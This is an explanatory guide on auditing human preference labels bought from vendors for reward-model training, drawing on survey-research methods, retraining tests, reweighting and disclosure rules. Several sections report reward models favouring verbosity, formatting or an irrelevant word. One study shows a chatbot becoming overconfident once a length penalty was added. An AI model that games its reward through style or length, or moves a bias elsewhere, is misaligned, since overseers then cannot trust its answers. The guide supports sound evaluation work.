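Across seven datasets, people's expressed preferences often conflicted. Contractors for HH-RLHF tended to choose answers that refused violent or illegal requests, but on LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, a refusal lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. Headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In one dataset, answers that stressed sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, mainly because people had asked about something else. A reward model could still learn to score such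 answers lower even when sustainability is relevant to the question.

The features explain only about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their representation of meaning is unlikely to capture correctness. An auditor still needs gold questions to check correctness.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, begin with a list of traits, such as politeness or confidence. An AI model marks which answer in each pair shows a trait more, and the software compares those marks with people's choices:

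strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more, and κ is the chance-corrected agreement between people's choices and the AI's marks. If an AI finds a warmer answer in 70% of pairs and people choose it in 60% of those pairs, κ is 0.20 and the strength, the product of relevance and κ, is 0.14. Clients that don't know which traits to list can use the method in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) to generate written principles from the labels.

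In 10,000 conversations from LMArena, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, compared with 0.11 for factual correctness. Correctness could score lower even if people care about it as much as layout, because two answers may differ in correctness far less often, which would lower its relevance. The scores also depend on how well the AI spots errors.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) studied which human values appear in a dataset. They drew up a list of values from philosophy journals, and five researchers used it to code 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. The team then trained a classifier to code the rest, along with two other datasets. It chose the right value in 84% of the 500 results checked. Information seeking was the main value in 37% of the hand-coded texts, and justice and human or animal rights in only 3%.

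This count has a serious flaw for an audit of contractors because it combines chosen and rejected answers, so it describes what the texts were about rather than what people preferred. A dataset in which contractors always rejected the answer that respected human rights would produce the same count as one in which they always chose it. An auditor could fix this by classifying the two answers in each pair separately and comparing the chosen answers with the rejected ones.

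### Using these methods to compare vendors

Findeis and colleagues provide a template for comparing vendors. In a dataset called MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had all judged the same 10,000 pairs. The researchers divided each human group's labels into two sets, which shows how much results vary within one kind of workforce:

| Trait of the chosen answer | Experts, two sets | Non-experts, two sets | GPT-4 Turbo |
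|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

All groups favoured the same traits, experts least strongly and the AI most strongly. Two sets from the same group never differed by more than 0.02, so the gap of 0.05 to 0.07 in verbosity is probably real. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI may rely on simpler rules of thumb.

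The fictional client can do the same with vendors X and Y, since both received the same mix of prompts. Suppose verbosity has a strength of 0.31 at Vendor X and 0.37 at Vendor Y. The published confidence intervals come from resampling comparisons rather than people, so the client shouldn't copy that calculation. If nearly every pair has a more verbose answer, the gap of 0.06 is about 2.7 standard errors at an intraclass correlation of 0.02, but about 1.3 at a correlation of 0.10.

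When using the method of Movva and colleagues, the client should learn one set of features from both vendors' pairs, then estimate each feature's effect separately for each vendor. If it learned the features separately, it might get "uses bullet points" from one vendor and "is well organised" from the other, and be unable to compare them.

### Retraining without the suspect labels

These methods describe the labels, but a reward model might ignore a weak pattern or pick up one that the tools missed. The direct test is to train reward models with and without the suspect labels. Suppose the client suspects 20 contractors, who made 4,000 of the 40,000 labels, because their time per comparison didn't rise with the length of the answers. It would then take these steps:

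1. Write 500 pairs of answers that differ only in length, with the same facts and tone. Have people check them, and keep them out of training.
2. Train a reward model on all 40,000 labels.
3. Train another from the same starting point, with the same settings, on the 36,000 labels that remain without the suspects.
4. As a control, train ten more, each time removing 4,000 labels at random.
5. Compare the average lead that each model gives the longer answer.

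The control is necessary because any change to the training data moves the scores a little. Suppose the suspects always choose the longer answer, and everyone else chooses it 55% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. With ideal fitting, the results might look like this:

| Training labels | Average lead of the longer answer |
|---|---|
| All 40,000 | 0.38 |
| Without the 20 suspects | 0.20 |
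| Without 4,000 random labels, ten runs | 0.33 to 0.43 |

Removing the suspected contractors' labels reduces the lead far more than random removals do, so those labels clearly affected the model. But about half of the lead remains, and it comes from the other 180 contractors. The client should look for its cause in the instructions.

A second control would remove 20 random contractors instead of 4,000 random labels, because removing whole contractors can shift the scores more. If the suspect contractors all work for Vendor Y, the random ones should too.

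The test is more informative when the client picks its suspects for something other than their preference for long answers, such as their timing. If it had picked the 20 people who most often chose long answers, removing them would have lowered the lead even if they had read carefully and sincerely preferred those answers.

The client can compare vendors by training one set of models on each vendor's 20,000 labels and scoring the same 500 pairs with each set. To compare two versions of the instructions, it needs to randomly assign contractors to one version or the other, as in a split-ballot test. If everyone switched to the new version in March, the comparison would also reflect anything else that changed that month.

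Fixed pairs can reveal faults that nobody intended. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) used a reward model to score 1,000 pairs of answers with similar content, where only one answer in each pair contained the word "AI". That answer got the higher score in 76.9% of pairs, because the word had accompanied better answers in the model's training data. Honest contractors who choose the better answer every time can therefore produce data that trains a reward model to give higher scores for an irrelevant feature.

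Movva and colleagues compared reward models trained on LMArena labels before and after flipping some of them. They found pairs in which one answer refused a request and the other contained unsafe content, and flipped up to 1,000 labels where this difference was greatest. The model trained on the original labels chose the right answer in only 8.9% of safety questions on the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. The model trained on the flipped labels scored 46.2%, and other results barely changed. A small group of labels can therefore do great harm in one area if they are all biased in the same direction. The models had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a client can probably afford a dozen training runs.

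### What benchmark accuracy misses

A reward model's overall accuracy can hide a fault like this, because safety questions are only part of the test. Testing on held-out labels from the same delivery is worse, because they also include the suspect annotators' choices, so removing those annotators from training can make the model look less accurate.

Accuracy also counts only which answer scores higher, but the chatbot's behavior depends on how much higher it scores. Suppose one reward model adds 0.4 points to longer answers and another adds 0.1. If the answers in every test pair differ in quality by at least 1 point, both models rank all the pairs correctly. But with λ at 0.1, the first makes the longer of two equally good answers 55 times as likely as the shorter one, and the second makes it less than 3 times as likely.

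Even a test aimed at the right feature can miss a new fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a penalty for every extra word fragment it produced. Its answers got shorter, but they also became overconfident, and it got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. These changes didn't occur without the penalty, so the pressure that had produced long answers apparently produced the new faults instead.

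Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish between a correction that removes a bias, one that moves it to another feature, and one that makes the answers worse. None of the 30 published bias-reduction methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. For the same reason, the 500 fixed pairs can show that the suspects' labels rewarded length, but not that removing those labels will improve the chatbot.

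Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend examining the answers that optimisation selects, using at least two starting models. Best-of-N selection lets the client do this with fairly little computation. Each starting model writes 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts. The reward models trained with and without the suspects then score the answers, and the client compares each reward model's top-scoring answer from every set of 16 for length, confidence, agreement with users' mistakes and factual accuracy. Full training optimises more strongly for reward than choosing among 16 answers does, so any fault found in this test is likely to get worse in full training, and the test may miss small faults.

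## Deciding whether to accept, repair or reject a delivery

After the audit, the client can usually keep some of the labels and send the rest back. In the invented order, the 20 suspect contractors supplied 4,000 of the 40,000 labels, so the client might accept the other 36,000 and dispute only those 4,000 with the vendors.

### Six options

| Option | Fault it suits | Main cost | Bias it can add |
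|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Occasional random mistakes | A reward model that understates preferences | Any habit the audit missed stays in |
| Relabel a part | Misread instructions, swapped answers, invented labels | The price of those labels again | The new contractors may have different tastes |
| Drop contractors | Fabrication or persistent carelessness | Fewer labels from fewer people | Careful people with unusual tastes disappear |
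| Reweight | Too few contractors from some groups | Less precise averages | A few people count many times |
| Retrain the reward model | A model that has already learned from bad labels | Computing time and new test pairs | The client may fix the fault it tests for and miss another |
| Refuse payment | Fabrication by the vendor, or a broken contract | A dispute and a delay | Contractors start guessing what the client will approve |

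Relabelling is the most direct repair, but relabelling only the choices that look wrong exaggerates the lead of the popular answer. Suppose the suspects clicked at random on pairs where 80% of careful people prefer one answer. About half of the random labels already favour that answer. If the client relabels only the other half, 80% of the new labels will favour it too. The popular answer then has 90% of the labels, and its lead in the reward model is 2.2 points instead of 1.4. To avoid this, the client should relabel all 4,000 comparisons, which costs $12,000 at $3 each, or a random sample of them.

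The client should decide whether to pay for labels separately from whether to train on them. A vendor that loses money on every label the client dislikes has a reason to remove unusual choices before delivery. The client should refuse to pay when it can show that the vendor broke the agreement, for example by logging reviews that never took place. If the problem came from ambiguous instructions, the client should pay for the work because it wrote them.

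### Dropping people who disagree

Vendors and clients often remove contractors who disagree with the majority. This catches some careless people, but it can remove many more careful ones.

Suppose that in half of the pairs, one answer contains a clear mistake, and careful contractors reject it 90% of the time. The other half are matters of taste. On those, 140 careful contractors choose the more popular answer 80% of the time, and another 50 careful contractors choose it 20% of the time. The remaining 10 contractors click at random. Average agreement with the popular choice is then 85% among the 140, 55% among the 50 and 50% among the random clickers. A cut-off of 65% removes the 10 random clickers and the 50 careful contractors with the less common taste.

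| Labels used | Lead of the correct answer | Lead of the popular answer on matters of taste |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 contractors | 1.99 | 0.55 |
| Without the 10 random clickers | 2.20 | 0.58 |
| Without all 60 below the cut-off | 2.20 | 1.39 |

Removing the 50 careful contractors does not improve accuracy, but it more than doubles the lead on matters of taste. The client could have avoided this by measuring agreement only on pairs with a clear mistake, where the careful minority scores 90% and the random clickers 50%.

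The client should report its results as this table does, first with all the labels and then after each exclusion. It should write the exclusion rules before seeing their effect and say how many people each rule removed. It should also compare the results with those from random exclusions, a comparison that was missing when Ghafouri and colleagues reported that removing inconsistent people flipped 18.6% of harm classifications. If a conclusion depends on one exclusion, readers can then judge that exclusion.

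### Reweighting with PAIR

Sometimes every contractor works carefully but the vendor hired an unrepresentative group. Pollsters deal with this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to labels in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies labels from the groups with too few contractors.

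The client first divides contractors into groups by a characteristic that affects their labels, and finds each group's share of the target population in a census or a good survey. It then calculates

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the contractors

copies to add = round(K × weight) − 1

The client picks K so that the weights round sensibly. Suppose 150 of the 200 contractors are under 40, but half of the chatbot's users are over 40. The weights are 0.67 for the younger group and 2 for the older one. Multiplying them by a K of 1.5 gives 1 and 3, so the client adds two copies of every older contractor's label. Without K, the weights would round to 1 and 2, and the older group would supply only 40% of the labels.

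The new file has 60,000 labels, but it still comes from 200 people. Unequal weights also make averages less precise. The equivalent number of equally weighted contractors is

(150 × 1 + 50 × 3)² / (150 × 1² + 50 × 3²) = 150

The loss is worse for very small groups. If 5 contractors have to represent 20% of users, each one supplies 4% of the total weight, and one careless contractor could seriously distort the results. The client should therefore finish checking individual contractors before applying any weights.

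### What the simulation found

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on simulated contractors. For each of 3,000 tweets from the earlier layout experiment, they used the share of 12 real contractors who had marked it offensive as a baseline. They then simulated a population in which half the people were less likely than the baseline to call the tweet offensive and half were more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative dataset had six labels per tweet from each group. An unbalanced one had six from the less sensitive group and three from the more sensitive one. PAIR corrected the unbalanced dataset by copying those three labels.

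The researchers trained a small language model on each dataset and measured its calibration by the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of real contractors who had marked the tweet. For offensive language, the unbalanced data made calibration worse, especially when the two types differed more. The model trained on the corrected data was about as well calibrated as the one trained on representative data. The F1 score, a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no decisions, hardly differed between them.

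An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have missed both the problem and the repair, just as it can miss a reward model's bias towards long answers.

PAIR did less well on hate speech. It didn't improve calibration across all the tweets, and for some sizes of difference the models trained on unbalanced data were better calibrated than the one trained on representative data. The simulation's design probably explains part of this. If no real contractor called a tweet hateful and the difference is 20 points, the less sensitive type can't go below 0%, while the more sensitive type rises to 20%. The representative dataset then averages 10% and the unbalanced one about 7%, which is closer to the true figure of zero. This problem disappears on difficult tweets, which 40% to 60% of contractors had marked, and on those PAIR appeared to help with hate speech too.

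The study had only two types of contractor, and group membership explained all the differences between them. Real clients have to guess which characteristics matter. Weighting by age won't correct for a preference that depends on education unless age and education are correlated. Contractors also sometimes give false information about themselves, and when someone works through a borrowed account, the recorded age and nationality are the owner's. Nobody has yet shown that PAIR improves a reward model trained on real preference labels.

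### Choosing the population

PAIR takes the target population as given, but a chatbot company has several to choose from. Suppose contractors in one country choose the warmer of two answers 62% of the time and contractors elsewhere choose it 50% of the time. If 10% of paying customers live in that country, the warmer answer gets 51.2% of the labels after weighting to customers. If 40% of all users live there, it gets 54.8% after weighting to users. Training can widen this gap. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.1 in the earlier formula), the ideal chatbot gives the warmer answer 62% of the time under customer weighting and 87% under user weighting.

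A client could reasonably want the data to represent users' preferences, since users read the answers. But a landlord may use a chatbot to write to a tenant, and the message also affects the tenant. The client could also defer to experts on medical questions and to the public on tone. It can use statistics to see what follows from each choice, but not to decide which is right. The easiest choice is a population with good census data, but ease is a poor reason to prefer it. A client that hasn't decided can calculate its main results for two or three populations and see whether they differ.

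Weighting cannot repair a badly worded task or invented labels. If every group took "better" to mean "longer", any mixture of the groups will favour long answers. Copying an invented label to give it more weight adds no real preference data.

### How much checking is enough

When auditors add more checks, the later ones often flag the same problems as earlier ones. Cohen and Warner (2021), in *How to get better survey data more efficiently*, measured this in the AmericasBarometer, a set of face-to-face opinion surveys run by the Latin American Public Opinion Project (LAPOP). They had 13,253 interviews from nine countries, including 933 (7%) that LAPOP had cancelled for poor quality. Each interview came with the results of 141 checks, some automatic and some by staff who listened to recordings.

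Cohen and Warner trained statistical models to predict which interviews LAPOP had cancelled and tested them on 3,313 others. The models typically gave a cancelled interview a 96% probability of cancellation when they used all 141 checks, and 93% when they used only the 30 most useful. Four of the ten best models caught more of the cancelled interviews with the shorter list. The shorter list also produced about 100 more false alarms, equal to roughly 3% of the interviews that LAPOP had kept. Cohen and Warner consider this increase slight, and for the data it probably is. But if the client withheld pay after every alarm, it would be serious for the people who wrongly lost pay.

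Of the 30 checks, the automatic ones covered interview length and the share of questions answered, while staff listened for skipped questions and checked that someone was actually answering. The disputed near-duplicate score came ninth. No single kind of check was enough, which supports combining timing, gold scores and repeats in an audit of labels.

But the models predicted LAPOP's decisions, which were sometimes wrong. An experienced auditor blindly reviewed 24 of the 158 interviews on which the models and LAPOP disagreed, and sided with the models in 12. LAPOP had also cancelled all the work of particularly bad interviewers, including interviews that looked fine, and the review suggested this was probably unnecessary. Similarly, a client could keep the early labels of someone who began rushing in the third week. It should be more cautious after finding that someone copied an AI model's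 choices, because such copying produces labels that look good.

The list of 30 doesn't transfer directly to labels, and it doesn't transfer perfectly even between surveys. Predictions were about 16% less accurate when the models came from a different country, but only about 4% less accurate when models from one round in Argentina were used to predict the next. A client that expects to place several orders could therefore run every check on the first delivery and, for later orders, keep only those that affected its decisions.

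### Dividing an audit budget

Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that runs many field surveys, advises teams to budget for back-checks while they are still designing a project. For the invented order, suppose both vendors charge $3 per comparison, or $120,000 in total, and the client sets aside 15% of that for the audit. The other prices here are also assumptions:

| Check | What the client buys | Cost |
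|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 100 questions at $20 each; 10 answers from every contractor; 30 more from the 20 lowest scorers | $9,800 |
| Repeats | 5 unchanged pairs from every contractor | $3,000 |
| Back-checks | 20 video sessions at $150 | $3,000 |
| Retraining | 500 test pairs at $3; 14 reward models at $50 | $2,200 |
| Total | | $18,000 |

Asking everyone 20 gold questions would cost $12,000, not counting the cost of writing them. Starting with 10 and following up on low scores is cheaper. With the mix of contractors assumed earlier, about 21 people would get 6 or fewer right, including 8 of the 10 who answer at random and only 2 of the 160 good ones. Timing records may reveal the others who answer at random, and they cost nothing extra if the contract requires them.

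The repeats are for comparing vendors, not for judging individuals. The budget doesn't cover swapped or reworded repeats, so the client has to test the wording in its pilot. The client should spread the repeats over everyone. A field team described in India Development Review first back-checked randomly chosen respondents, found that this missed errors specific to individual interviewers, and switched to covering each interviewer's work.

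Half of the video sessions could go to flagged contractors and half to five people chosen at random from each vendor. If 30 of a vendor's 100 accounts were false, five random sessions would have about a five-in-six chance of including at least one of them. A client with other reasons to distrust a vendor should move money from the gold questions to the video sessions. A client that asked for personal taste should move some of the gold-question money to repeats.

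The retraining budget covers comparisons between models trained with and without the suspect labels, random controls for those comparisons, and one model per vendor. If removing the suspect labels hardly changes the scores, the client can stop investigating them for training purposes, though it may still need to settle payment for them. A further check is worth buying only if its result could change what the client does. It may be reasonable to spend $240 on extra questions and a video session to check a contractor who supplied $600 of labels, but $1,000 is hard to justify unless the evidence points to a wider fraud.

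### What survey firms have to disclose

A client that publishes a dataset, or makes claims about a model trained on one, also has to decide how much of this to reveal. Survey firms have detailed rules. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, lists what researchers should disclose when they release results and what they should supply within 30 days of a request. Most of the list has an obvious counterpart in labels:

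| Survey disclosure | Counterpart for preference labels |
|---|---|
| Exact wording and instructions | Every version of the guide |
| How the firm recruited people, and whether it paid them | Vendors, countries and pay |
| Number of human responses, and any weighting | Number of contractors, labels from each, and any copying |
| Quality checks and exclusions | Gold questions, repeats, and labels removed |
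| What AI did, and how people checked it | Whether AI chose, edited or reviewed labels |
| On request: training and supervision of interviewers | Vendor training and the reviewers' role |

The 2026 code adds rules on AI that weren't in AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021). It doesn't count AI-generated responses as participants, and it reserves words such as "survey" for data that come mainly from people. By the same standard, a vendor shouldn't sell an AI model's choices as human preference data. The code also now requires researchers to state explicitly if they applied no weights or took no steps to check quality.

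AAPOR's Transparency Initiative recognises organisations that promise to follow these disclosure rules. Joining is voluntary and free, and reviewers look at sample reports every two years. They check only whether a firm disclosed its methods, so a firm can pass with poor methods honestly described. A firm that hires another to do the fieldwork must ask it for this information, and a firm that only does fieldwork must give the information to the study's sponsor, even if the sponsor never publishes it. A similar rule would oblige label vendors to tell their clients how they worked.

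The standard ISO 20252 governs how a research firm works rather than what it publishes. ISO's *Market, opinion and social research, including insights and data analytics* (2019) makes the service provider ultimately responsible for outsourced research. The standard has sections on back-checks, monitoring and validation reports, according to a contents list from DIN, Germany's standards body. The 2026 edition adds requirements for AI and automation and strengthens those on data quality, according to Insights Association's *CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard*. More than 400 research agencies hold independent certification. The association's subsidiary sells such certification, so the association has a financial interest in praising the standard.

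### What label collectors and AI developers disclose

Researchers have proposed similar rules for datasets. In Bender and Friedman's data statements (2018), collectors describe the people who labelled the data, including their demographics. In Gebru and colleagues' datasheets, from the same year, collectors report who gathered the data, how much those people earned, and how the data was cleaned. Both schemes are voluntary and predate the large market in preference labels. A vendor could follow either one without revealing that one person produced a tenth of the data.

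Large AI developers generally publish much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Three of the questions concern people who produce training data: which sources the company used, what instructions it gave, and how much the workers earned, where they lived and what protections they had. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

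The fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive about contractors, because the researchers changed the questions and raised the standard for several of them, and the average covers topics ranging from energy use to government contracts. But other evidence also suggests that companies disclose little. Amazon, Google and Meta refused to name their labelling services in 2025, and Anthropic gave only one line about preference data for Claude Opus 5 in 2026. *HelpSteer3-Preference* names its vendors and gives contractor counts, which shows that developers can disclose more.

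### Secrecy and openness

Keeping some checks secret protects the data, since contractors can get around gold questions and time limits that they know about. LAPOP told its interviewers that it would record parts of their interviews and track their locations, but they didn't know about most of the other checks. Some interviewers still cheated in ways they knew LAPOP was likely to catch, so announcing a check doesn't always prevent cheating.

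Companies also have commercial reasons for confidentiality. A guide can reveal what a developer plans to build next, and AAPOR's own code requires researchers to keep clients' proprietary information confidential. Contractors' privacy is a stronger reason. If a public file lists age, country and language, and only one contractor is a Finnish speaker over 60, that person can be identified even with the name removed. Weights can also identify people, because a very high weight indicates someone from a rare group.

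But outsiders can't check a claim that a chatbot reflects human preferences if they don't know whose preferences the company collected or which ones it threw away. Secrecy can also hide the fact that a company ran no checks. Survey research hasn't solved this either. Cohen and Warner found that survey firms had become more open about sampling and response rates but still kept most of their quality control private.

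The client can avoid much of the conflict by publishing the kinds of checks it used and their results, but not the live gold questions or exact cut-offs. It can release gold questions once no contractor will see them again. It can report contractors' characteristics in groups large enough to hide individuals, and let an independent auditor see the full records under a confidentiality agreement. For the invented order, it could say that 200 contractors at two vendors made 40,000 labels, give the range of pay, and show the main results with and without the 20 suspects, none of which would help a contractor cheat on the next order.
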